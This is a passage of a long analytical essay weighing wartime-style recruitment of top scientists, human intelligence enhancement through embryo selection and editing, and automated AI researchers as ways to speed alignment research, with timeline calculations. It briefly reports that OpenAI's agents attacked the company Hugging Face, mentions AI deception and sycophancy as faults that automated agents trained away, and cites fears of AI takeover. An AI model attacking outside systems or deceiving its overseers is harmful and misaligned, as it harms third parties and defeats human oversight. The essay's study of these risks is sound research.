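Before 1940, clusters that later received more OSRD money grew no faster than those that received less. Afterward, doubling the OSRD share was associated with 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the Radiation Laboratory, patents in communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their earlier level, and by 1965 had risen to more than ten times that level. Much of the overall growth came from newcomers rather than from the people and companies that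 had worked for OSRD.

The method shows that some places pulled ahead of others, perhaps partly by attracting inventors from elsewhere. But American patenting in OSRD's fields also grew faster than foreign patenting after the war, so the country probably gained overall. These effects lasted much longer than those of the peacetime grants for specific topics, which mostly faded within a few years. Radar and electronics had military and commercial customers ready to pay for more work. An alignment project might have a smaller lasting effect if companies did not need its results to sell their products.

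Nobody appears to have counted how many wartime scientists changed fields permanently. The Radiation Laboratory closed at the end of 1945, and most of its physicists went back to universities, often with new tools. Edward Purcell used what he had learned about radio waves to help discover nuclear magnetic resonance, the effect behind MRI scanners. Los Alamos lost more than half its staff within about a year. From Bletchley, Max Newman returned to academic mathematics and started a computing laboratory, while Hugh Alexander, a chess champion, spent the rest of his career breaking codes.

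Few of the scientists OSRD moved had gone far from their own fields. Gross and Sampat note that academic physicists, not engineers, led most of OSRD's major programs, but these physicists were still working with radio waves, atoms and electronics. Stanislaw Ulam, a pure mathematician, made one of the longer moves. He joined Los Alamos in 1944, returned after a brief absence and worked there for about 20 years. The large penalty that scientists usually face when they enter a distant field may therefore have been small for most of the people OSRD moved, whereas a number theorist who took up machine learning would have more to learn.

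### Which wartime conditions does alignment share?

Scientists in 1941 broadly agreed about the threat. Some had fled the Nazis, and once the country was at war nearly all had friends or relatives in uniform. Conant later reflected that people "outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle". AI researchers disagree about whether their work could cause a catastrophe, and many of those who expect one think it is years away. The forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI* sketches one way humanity might survive, in which leading scientists accept the danger only when AGI is months or a few years away. A government could then recruit quickly, but the recruits would have little time to work.

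Pay was not the main attraction for wartime scientists, which should encourage anyone who doubts that money can recruit a Fields medalist. At Los Alamos, academics' salaries were generally based on what their universities had paid them, and some technicians hired at industrial rates earned more. The scientists accepted these terms because their colleagues were already there, their universities were willing to release them, and they believed the work would help win the war. An alignment funder who offered modest pay without these other attractions would not be recreating the wartime conditions.

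A government could supply some of what is missing by asking employers to grant leave, giving researchers secure access to the most capable models, and providing more computing than a charity can afford. The British government's Alignment Project already does a little of this with grants. A democratic government is unlikely to draft mathematicians in peacetime, but a request from a president might be enough for many people. Vannevar Bush's committee had attracted most of the top physicists before the United States entered the war.

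Wartime researchers also found out quickly whether they were right. A radar set either detected the plane or didn't, and a correct Enigma setting produced readable German. In 1944, measurements at Los Alamos showed that a simple design for a plutonium bomb would not work, and within weeks Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around another design, which the mathematician John von Neumann helped make work. Many alignment experiments give clear answers about present models, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a method will control a system more capable than its makers.

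The lack of such a test matters more than the lack of a draft. If *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is right that researchers can make steady progress by experimenting on successive models, alignment resembles radar, and a government could productively employ thousands of people. But alignment resembles synthetic penicillin if Yudkowsky and Wentworth are right that the basic ideas are missing, and mobilizing many researchers might then fail to produce a solution. Funders could prepare for either possibility by compiling their own "Bible", a list of mathematicians and scientists who would take leave in an emergency and the questions each could work on.

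### Proposals for a Manhattan Project on AI safety

*A+AI* (2024) proposes a crash research project on alignment and other AI threats, with thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of researchers under international control. It compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose peak workforce it puts at about 40,500, excluding construction workers. Most of those workers ran factories, so Los Alamos, with 2,500 staff, is a better guide to how many researchers such a project might need. Even that is about four times the number of technical staff at AI safety organizations in September 2025.

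The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) relies more on state power. It would compel the leading AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on alignment. The riskiest models would run only in government data centers cut off from outside networks, and academics would get access to large models to study how they work inside. That access would remove an obstacle unrelated to talent, because outside researchers often cannot examine the systems they want to make safe.

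Critics of such projects object that alignment has no defined target. *A+AI* quotes Kaushik and Korda's complaint that ten thousand researchers would have "ten thousand different ideas" about what AI safety means, and responds by proposing to start with a relatively small project. Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges* argues that the Manhattan Project's engineering approach depended on a specific goal, which AI development lacks. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out that people don't even agree on what "value alignment" means.

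Two other critics doubt that there is a single problem to solve. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* argues that AI systems and the human aims they should follow will both keep changing, so no paper could settle alignment permanently. *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026) questions the assumptions that alignment is all-or-nothing, mainly technical, achievable in practice and easy to turn into something measurable.

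These objections are stronger against a single Manhattan Project than against a program like OSRD, which worked on dozens of problems at once. In *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects*, Gross and Sampat (2023) call OSRD the better analogy for some modern research problems. An alignment version could fund tests for deception, mathematical theory and methods of human supervision without first deciding which of them counts as alignment research. But OSRD's scientists worked with officers who needed a particular device and could try it in the field. Each part of an alignment program would need someone in that position, such as a team that tries to break every proposed safeguard.

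### Could mobilization build the danger?

The mobilization of physicists to build the atomic bomb produced a weapon that the German threat had not required, and it helped the Soviet Union get one sooner. Many of the physicists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but it was nowhere near doing so. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the work continued after Germany surrendered. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed the design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

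The same thing could happen with AI, because people often use the comparison to argue for building it. Martin and Halina describe many calls for a Manhattan-style effort to develop AI, with no particular focus on safety. In 2025, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and two coauthors warned that treating the race for superintelligence as a Manhattan Project could backfire by provoking rival countries (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* adds that people who think a big enough project will solve alignment may accept irresponsibly fast AI development.

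Even a project devoted to safety might do capabilities research. The Foundation for American Innovation wants the government to train models far more powerful than companies can profitably build, including some that may be dangerous. It argues that researchers would learn about the dangers years earlier, under controlled conditions, and might obtain firm evidence for stopping AI development altogether. The argument is serious because some failures may appear only in more capable systems. But others could steal or copy the trained model, and the officials who paid for it might want to use it.

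Theorists would add less to this danger than engineers who train larger models. A government could begin with projects that need only existing models or none, and require separate approval from people outside the project for any larger training run. When Bush's committee was deciding whether to expand its fission research, it asked outside physicists whether the work held military promise, but not whether the world would be safer without it.

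## How many exceptional researchers could enhancement produce, and when?

Even in wartime, a government can recruit only scientists who already exist, but enhancement could add to their number. How much it would help depends on how much it raises ability and how able the researchers need to be.

### What a higher average does at the extremes

About one person in 32,000, or roughly 250,000 people now alive, has an IQ at least 4 standard deviations (SDs) above the mean. A bell curve falls so steeply there that a small rise in a group's average makes such people much more common in it. A rise of 0.3 SD, or 4.5 IQ points, would multiply their number by 3.4, and a rise of 1 SD would multiply it by about 43.

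The next table gives the expected numbers among a million children, assuming they vary around their new average as much as other people vary around the old one.

| Rise in average | Children above 4 SDs | Children above 7 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0.000001 |
| 0.3 SD (4.5 points) | 108 | 0.00001 |
| 1 SD (15 points) | 1,350 | 0.001 |
| 2 SDs (30 points) | 23,000 | 0.3 |
| 3.3 SDs (50 points) | 252,000 | 120 |
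| 7 SDs (105 points) | 999,000 | 500,000 |

Enhancement could multiply the number of exceptional children born through IVF and still add few in absolute terms. IVF accounts for over a million births a year, according to *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk*. If a million of these children each gained 0.3 SD, 76 more children a year would score more than 4 SDs above the mean. The world's roughly 130 million yearly births already include about 4,100 such children.

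The expected number of people alive at 7 SDs above the average is about 0.01, so a recruiter has nobody to approach. Raising the average by 1 SD would barely change this, because only one child in a billion would reach that level. Only strong enhancement therefore yields people whom recruiters could not find, since modest enhancement just adds more of the kind they already can.

### Choosing among embryos

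Embryo selection is already on sale. A typical IVF cycle produces four or five viable embryos. A clinic takes a few cells from each, and a company reads the DNA and adds up thousands of tiny genetic effects into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as intelligence. The parents can then implant the embryo with the highest score. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the average gain is

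gain = k(n) × s

Here s is the SD of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, and k(n) is the number of SDs by which the best of n embryos typically exceeds their average. The value of k(n) is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand.

*Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) sets s at 7.5 points. In its simulation of 10 million couples, as quoted in *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), choosing the best of ten embryos adds 11.5 points. But an s of 7.5 is roughly what a test would give if it captured all the inherited differences between siblings, and existing tests capture far less.

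A 2019 study in *Cell* put the gain from embryo selection at about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). In September 2026 the startup Nucleus Genomics claimed about 5 points with five embryos and 7 with ten, which implies an s of about 4.6. Its headline figure of 14 points compares the best of ten embryos with the worst, but parents who skipped the test would usually get an average one. *How to Make Superbabies*, which argues for the technology, gives a gain of 3 to 7 points for another company, Heliospect.

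Nucleus reports that its score accounts for about 19 percent of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings, after correcting for measurement error in a short test. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) found a within-family association of about 0.45, or roughly 20 percent of the variance. Both results depend heavily on siblings from the same British database, the UK Biobank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were independent.

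Critics suspect that such scores partly measure upbringing. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that genetically similar people tend to live in the same regions and share social circumstances. Emily Merchant notes in a UC Davis article that a score for educational attainment explains about 15 percent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 percent among siblings. The objection is weaker for the new intelligence score, which kept about 88 percent of its association with ability when the researchers compared siblings. However, it kept only 66 percent of its effect among African Americans, which would reduce a 7-point gain to less than 5.

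*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calculates that even an ideal score of this type would add only 6 points with ten embryos. The American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The company could be right about the average gain and still be wrong to promise accuracy, because a score that explains 19 percent of the variance would pick the higher-IQ embryo out of two about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

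Some of the gain is lost during IVF, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that choosing among ten embryos with the best polygenic score available in 2016 could add about 3 IQ points. The estimate fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points after accounting for egg counts and losses in two groups of real patients. Branwen doubts that this kind of selection will ever add more than about half an SD. A gain of 0.3 SD is therefore a generous guess for an ordinary patient, even with today's better scores.

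All these gains are predictions. According to City News Service's *Super babies?*, hundreds of children had been born after such screening as of 2025, and the oldest were a little over five, so it will be years before anyone can compare a large group of them with their siblings as adults.

Selection is also an expensive way to add exceptional people. One patient interviewed for CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* spent about $10,000 on screening. With a gain of 0.3 SD, it takes about 13,000 screened children to produce one extra person above 4 SDs, which would cost about $130 million at that price. Parents would pay most of this for their own reasons, but subsidizing screening would be a very poor investment for a funder seeking researchers.

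### Growing eggs and sperm from stem cells

If laboratories could turn skin or blood cells into eggs, parents could choose among hundreds of embryos. With s at 4.6, the best of a thousand would gain about 15 points, or 1 SD. That is less than three times the gain from choosing among five, because each further improvement requires many more embryos than the last.

Iterated embryo selection would get around this by breeding several generations in the laboratory. Scientists would select the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these into new embryos. Shulman and Bostrom expected each round to take six months or less. They judged that selection alone would have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years, but that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could enable very large changes.

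At 7 points a round, a rise of 7 SDs would take 15 rounds, or about seven and a half years. It would probably take longer, because each round uses up some of the useful variation and the score becomes less accurate as the DNA is reshuffled. The children might be only distantly related to the couples raising them.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) favors related techniques that select whole chromosomes or cells before an embryo exists. He estimates that one of them could raise the polygenic score itself by more than 10 SDs for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work, once someone has developed the necessary biology. The score he uses explains only a little over a ninth of the variance in IQ, so IQ would rise by about a third as much (√(1/9) = 1/3), or 3.3 SDs, which is his figure of 50 IQ points.

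A gain of 50 points would be extraordinary, but it falls well short of his own target of 7 SDs. Of a thousand such children, about 250 would pass 4 SDs and probably none would pass 7, since the odds of that are about one in 8,000. The program would mostly create people as able as the quarter of a million already alive. With the newer score's association of 0.45, the same amount of selection would add 4.5 SDs, and about one child in 160 would pass 7. Choosing exceptionally able parents would raise that share further.

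Making the eggs and sperm is the main obstacle, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2016 Japanese scientists grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in a dish and obtained healthy pups, though only a few percent of the embryos survived to birth. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and got the eggs to discard about half the chromosomes. Few of these eggs grew into early embryos after fertilization, and those that did had abnormal chromosomes. The startup Conception is trying to make human eggs from blood cells, but no one appears to have reported a child from any such method.

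Benson-Tilsen thinks the hardest remaining step is getting the epigenome right, meaning the chemical marks that help determine which genes a cell uses. Cells grown in a laboratory usually lack the pattern of marks that allows natural eggs and sperm to produce a healthy embryo.

### Editing embryos

Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, usually with CRISPR, a tool that can alter a chosen sequence. Branwen estimates that each useful variant adds about 0.2 IQ points, that perhaps five edits are safe, and that as few as one in ten of the variants in a score affect intelligence. The others are only markers, which people tend to inherit together with a nearby variant that does affect it. Selection can use markers, but editing one would not change intelligence. If only one in ten variants has an effect, the expected gain from five edits is 5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.1 IQ points.

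Even if scientists knew which variants to change, a rise of 7 SDs would take about 525 edits in the same embryo. In 2019 researchers made around 2,600 edits in a single cell, up from the previous record of about 60, but they were changing many copies of one repeated sequence rather than hundreds of different places. Benson-Tilsen's approach is to edit stem cells over several rounds, but scientists would still have to turn a laboratory cell into a healthy child.

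Nobody has shown that embryo editing can raise a child's intelligence. The only gene-edited children known to exist are three in China. The scientist He Jiankui edited their embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, and went to prison for it. In 2025 the American startup Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be safe.

### Would adult methods be faster?

A treatment for adults would avoid the 20-year wait for children to grow up, and researchers could offer it to people who were already exceptional. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that editing genes in adult brains could add at most 2 or 3 SDs. Someone who started at 4 SDs above the mean and gained 3 would reach 7. No treatment has yet raised a healthy adult's intelligence by anything close to one SD.

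Benson-Tilsen argues that developing a treatment that makes adults smarter would probably take decades. Researchers can study living people to learn which genes matter, but they have no comparable record of treatments that raise adult intelligence. They would have to try one intervention after another on volunteers, and each trial might take months or years, partly because people would need time to learn new ways of thinking. Animal experiments could test whether a treatment is safe but not whether it improves human reasoning, and practice at IQ tests would make the results harder to interpret.

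Adult brains are also harder to change. They have pruned many connections and lost much of the flexibility of childhood, and the skull and blood-brain barrier keep treatments out. Benson-Tilsen thinks that brain implants connecting distant areas might need more than a million links to have a major effect. Present implants have fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record. If each tenfold increase took three years, reaching a million would take at least six years, and only then would anyone find out whether the idea worked. He also considers simulating a human brain on a computer, but thinks that even partial success could produce a dangerous AI.

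Benson-Tilsen's argument is strongest at present levels of funding. Embryo research benefits from existing work on infertility and inherited disease, while adult enhancement has no comparable market to support it. If someone started an adult program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he would probably leave reprogenetics to join it. He gives good reasons to expect adult methods to be slow, but they could still be quick, whereas embryo methods would be slow however much money went into them.

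### How long would the children take?

With every embryo method, a child would take 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher. Prodigies might be ready a few years sooner (Terence Tao had his doctorate by 21). The next table is based on the optimistic assumption that the laboratory methods become safe and reliable in 2036.

| Route | Estimated gain | Position in late 2026 | First researchers |
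|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | 5–7 points, before IVF losses | On sale | 2047–2052, for births in 2027 |
| Selection using lab-grown eggs or sperm | 15 points from one round, 50 or more from stronger methods | Live births in mice only | 2057–2062 |
| Embryo editing | 0.1–1 point with five edits | Three known children, edited for another purpose | 2057–2062 |
| Gene editing in adults | 30–45 points at most | No demonstrated gain | Unknown |

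Caution could add decades to these dates. Benson-Tilsen thinks that embryo methods need little testing of whether they raise intelligence, because billions of living people already provide the evidence. But that evidence doesn't cover strong enhancement, since nobody has seen a person 7 SDs above the mean. If a program followed Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to go slowly, moving from 3 SDs to 5 and then to 7, and waited each time until the latest children were ten and evidently healthy, it would take at least 20 years longer. The risk that AI arrives first is therefore much more serious for enhancement than for recruitment.

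### What if the bell curve or the tests fail?

Every number above 4 SDs depends on a bell curve still holding there. Suppose the number of people above a given level instead fell by a factor of about 27 for each SD beyond 3, which is the bell curve's rate of decline at 3 SDs. Roughly 20 people now alive would then be above 7 SDs, and a recruiter could look for them. Raising a group's average by 1 SD would then make people above 4 SDs about 27 times as common, instead of 43 times. Exceptional people could also be rarer than a bell curve implies.

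The genetic predictions require a similar extrapolation. A polygenic score adds a fixed amount for each variant, regardless of the person's other variants. This works reasonably well for ordinary people, but nobody has ever had a score 10 standard deviations above average. At that level, some combinations of variants might stop helping or do harm.

It would matter even more if test scores stopped tracking research ability. If the two have a correlation of 0.5 and the link is causal, people 7 SDs above the mean on the test would average only 3.5 SDs above it in research ability. About one person in 4,300 is at least that able, which is nearly two million people alive today. In the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, higher scores still helped even among very able children, but the ablest group began only about 3.7 SDs above the mean, and strong enhancement would go almost twice as far.

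### Does alignment need people at 7 SDs?

Benson-Tilsen believes that surviving the creation of AGI will require answers to philosophical problems that nobody alive could solve in the few decades available. He chose 7 SDs as a level beyond anyone living, and would stop there because larger changes are riskier. This reasoning sets a target above the present population but gives no evidence that alignment requires 7 SDs. If 4 SDs were enough, recruiters could find the people now, and if alignment needed 9, a program that reached 7 might still not produce anyone able to solve it.

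Yudkowsky and Soares admit that enhancement might fail, and they don't say how many researchers it could produce. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that biotech researchers have told them of promising approaches. They recommend investing in enhancement alongside other ways forward that don't depend on AI.

Another reason for doubt is that natural selection should probably have already made any simple change that raises intelligence without drawbacks. Enthusiasts call this Algernon's law, after the mouse in the story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence does not last. Benson-Tilsen answers that evolution worked under limits that no longer apply. A brain that needs more energy is no longer much of a disadvantage, for example, and deliberate selection can remove slightly harmful mutations faster than nature does. Branwen adds that genes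 associated with intelligence also tend to be associated with better health. These are good arguments for modest gains, but the evidence on health comes from people within the normal range of intelligence.

Alignment research may also need scarce qualities other than intelligence. Benson-Tilsen expects wisdom, creativity and sanity to be even harder to enhance, so he wants the technology to reach enough families that some children will have these qualities by chance. Suppose one person in a thousand has enough of these qualities for alignment research, and the qualities are unrelated to IQ. A program would then need a thousand people above 7 SDs to expect one suitable researcher, which would take about 8 million children at an average gain of 50 points. If these qualities tend to accompany high intelligence, the program would need far fewer children.

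## Which strategy yields more alignment research before it is too late?

A recruited scientist could start work next year, while enhanced researchers would probably start in the late 2050s, but there might be many of them. One way to compare the strategies is to count the years of alignment research each would produce before the arrival of decisive AI, meaning AI so capable that any further work on aligning it would come too late.

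### A worked comparison

For recruiting, suppose a funder makes 200 offers to scientists at least 4 SDs above the average. One in ten accepts, half of those stay in alignment, and each is 60 percent as effective as before changing fields. That gives the equivalent of 6 researchers (200 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6), starting in 2027.

Suppose the laboratory methods for enhancement become safe in 2036, and parents use them to have 10,000 children in 2037, with an average gain of 50 IQ points. About a quarter of the children would score more than 4 standard deviations above the population mean. If 1 percent of those chose alignment research, there would be 25 researchers (10,000 × 0.25 × 0.01), who would start in 2059 at age 22.

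Suppose also that everyone works for 20 years unless decisive AI arrives first, and that h is the chance of its arriving in any one year. N researchers who start after a delay of d years then complete, on average, this many years of work:

N × [(1 − h)^(d+1) + (1 − h)^(d+2) + … + (1 − h)^(d+20)]

The delay d is 0 for the recruits and 32 for the enhanced researchers.

| Yearly chance of decisive AI | Even chance of arrival by | Researcher-years from recruiting | Researcher-years from enhancement |
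|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2049 | 89 | 139 |
| 5% | 2040 | 73 | 59 |
| 10% | 2033 | 47 | 7 |
| 15% | 2031 | 33 | 0.8 |

The two strategies produce equal totals when the yearly chance is about 4.4 percent, which gives a 50 percent chance of arrival by 2042. Doubling the number of offers or births doubles that strategy's total. Doubling the yearly chance from 5 to 10 percent cuts recruiting's total by about a third but divides enhancement's by nearly nine, so the comparison depends most on this input.

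But some of the other inputs could be wrong by much more than a factor of two. If IQ followed a bell curve worldwide, about 11 million people would score above 145. The whole AI safety field had about 1,100 staff in 2025, so at most about one in 10,000 of those people worked on AI safety. If enhanced people chose alignment at that rate, enhancement would produce 0.6 researcher-years instead of 59.

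The required level of ability matters even more. If only people above 7 SDs could make progress, recruiting would produce nothing, and these 10,000 children would produce an expected 0.03 researcher-years. Enhancement would then need far more children or much larger gains.

The comparison overstates the case for enhancement by treating a high test score as equal to a proven research record. It also counts only one round of each strategy. A funder could repeat the offers, but the most willing people would presumably accept first, while parents could keep having enhanced children at the same rate or faster.

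### Benson-Tilsen's reply on timing

Benson-Tilsen answers the objection that enhancement is too slow with a similar calculation. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives between year 40 and year 50 is 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about 5 percent. In those cases, finishing a solution in year 40 instead of year 50 would mean it was ready before AGI arrived. With a yearly chance of 10 percent, the figure is about 1 percent, which he still considers very valuable when the alternative is extinction.

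In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), he modeled the plan in more detail. He assumed that enhanced people could start contributing 20 years after a method of enhancement exists, and that they would then have to complete ten stages of research in sequence, averaging two years each. With a 5 percent yearly chance of AGI, having the method in five years instead of ten lowers the risk of catastrophe in his model by 2.3 percentage points. With a 10 percent yearly chance, it lowers the risk by only 0.4 points.

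He made these assumptions to keep the model simple, and some favor the plan. He assumed that AGI is certain to be disastrous unless the researchers finish first, and that they always succeed if they have enough time. Even so, with a 5 percent chance of AGI arriving each year and a method ready in five years, they would finish before AGI only about 10 percent of the time.

It is also unclear whether anyone could bring the method forward by five years. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, his essay on how human intelligence amplification (HIA) might increase the danger from AI, one person guessed that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong enhancement technically possible within five or ten years. Another, who admitted to not having looked into it, guessed that the whole process would take about 50 years, including a cautious first generation of children.

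A constant yearly chance of AGI also assumes that we learn nothing from years passing without it. If AGI had not arrived by 2060, we would still give it a 5 percent chance of arriving the next year. This is unrealistic, because a long delay would suggest that present methods had failed.

Allowing for that can help Benson-Tilsen's argument. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that present methods lead to decisive AI, in which case it has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year, and a 30 percent chance that they don't, in which case the yearly chance is 2 percent. Decisive AI then has an even chance of arriving within five years. The chance that it arrives between years 40 and 50 is 2.4 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if the yearly chance were constant and the median were still five years. Forecasters who expect AI very soon can therefore still see some value in enhancement if they seriously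 doubt that present methods are enough.

Benson-Tilsen has such doubts. He thinks AI systems have improved quickly mainly by absorbing what people have already written, and that they still lag well behind people at learning from few examples and forming new concepts.

### Current forecasts and the prospects for a pause

Published forecasts differ by more than 20 years, partly because they predict different things. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. An expert panel assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute gives a median of 2050 for AI that beats a top-10-percent professional on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If the yearly chance is constant, that median implies about 3 percent a year, which would favor enhancement in the worked comparison.

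Most other recent forecasts favor recruiting by a wide margin. The AI Futures Project predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the project's forecasts had shortened slightly by August. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent in November, according to the business site Inc. Russia.

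Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. Those who overestimated it were mostly heads of AI companies, and only by a little.

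The boldest forecasts have not fully come true, however. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in AI 2027, their earlier scenario of a rapid takeoff. They later revised this figure to about 75 percent. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is growing. This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027. But even if it arrived ten years later, enhanced children would still be in primary school or not yet born.

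Enhancement therefore depends heavily on a long pause. If a pause lowered the yearly chance of decisive AI from 10 percent to 2 percent, the chance that enhanced researchers start work in time would rise from 3 to 52 percent. Benson-Tilsen thinks regulators could control huge training runs, because data centers are easy to find, but would struggle to stop theoretical research that needs only ordinary computers. If so, a pause would reduce the yearly chance of decisive AI but not eliminate it.

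The pauses tried so far have been much shorter and narrower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training on its latest models, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August OpenAI also restricted work on its most capable model, Astra. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class experiments fell by 59 percent, but growth in other models' share of the hardware offset about 85 percent of the fall. A pause lasting decades would have to cover substitute models too, in every country able to build them.

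Some experts want much more than two weeks. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. If a pause lasts until researchers have improved alignment and security enough, recruiting more researchers could shorten it.

### Automated alignment researchers

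AI systems may do much of the research before most recruits have settled in. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects it to be able to do alignment research too. People still choose the priorities and judge the results, and over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed human intervention.

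*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the most detailed test of automated alignment research. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear, in small, publicly available models. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had not seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

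For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model fees, at roughly $4 per agent per hour, plus the cost of computing for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

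The agents had large advantages over the human researchers. They could revise their methods after seeing a score, which the researchers could not do, and their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which did well by luck. In Anthropic's summary, the agents eliminated 85 percent of the deception problem and people eliminated 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over several proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison between agents and people, and they note that leading researchers at AI companies might have done better.

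The study's agents also did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own, in 30 runs of each kind. If that holds more widely, a funder gains little by hiring people to suggest ideas for problems that already have good tests.

Success on a test may not carry over to a real product. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in an earlier experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that Claude agents beat human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The Decoder reported that the results vanished in production. The August study came closer to real use. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. But the score covered only the same ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive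 extensive further training.

Progress on many important alignment questions can't be measured with a score. Carlsmith distinguishes research that improves a number, ordinary science that experiments or proofs can check, and conceptual research that people can judge only by thinking about it. He is most optimistic about automating the first two, because they can be checked reliably, and hopes that AI systems doing that work could help people evaluate the conceptual research.

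Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could fail even if the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone. Training them to win human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Copies of the same model may also share mistakes, so a hundred studies that agree could be much weaker evidence than they seem. People might discover such mistakes only after deploying an unsafe system.

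Mathematics can be much easier to check than alignment research. A computer can check each step of a proof written in the language Lean, but there is no such check for alignment's hardest claims. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, which contained more than 17 million lines of Lean. Inc. Russia reported that an MIT specialist had completed a series of independent technical checks within a week, although mathematicians still have to make sense of the proof.

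Automation therefore probably makes recruits who would mostly run experiments less valuable and people who can judge machine-made research more valuable. Suppose judging takes a fifth of a researcher's time and machines take over all the other work. A researcher could then oversee five times as much research, but one with poor judgment could also approve five times as many mistakes. Mathematicians recruited for their proofs would be well suited to finding gaps in formal arguments, but Yudkowsky doubts they could tell which arguments matter for alignment.

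Enhanced researchers would arrive decades after OpenAI's target date. Carlsmith considers them a fallback in case neither today's researchers nor AI systems of similar ability can solve alignment. He supports ethical and cautious work on enhancement, but worries that relying on it would require holding AI back for too long.

### Would the extra talent make AI more dangerous?

Exceptional people may not choose to work on alignment, whether or not they were enhanced. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* observed that almost none of the millions of people with IQs above 145 work on AI risk, even now, and concluded that high intelligence comes with little of the judgment needed to set priorities. But many of them may have considered the danger and disagree about it, or may never have received a serious offer. Recruiters could test the second possibility now by making offers, but it would be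 20 years before enhanced children could respond to one.

Some of the extra talent would also go into capabilities research. Benson-Tilsen has argued both sides of this question. In his essay on the dangers, he suggests that AI companies would use money and status to attract enhanced people, as they do with gifted people today despite all the warnings. He also thinks theoretical AI research, which regulators would struggle to stop, would speed up more than most other work because it depends especially on difficult new ideas.

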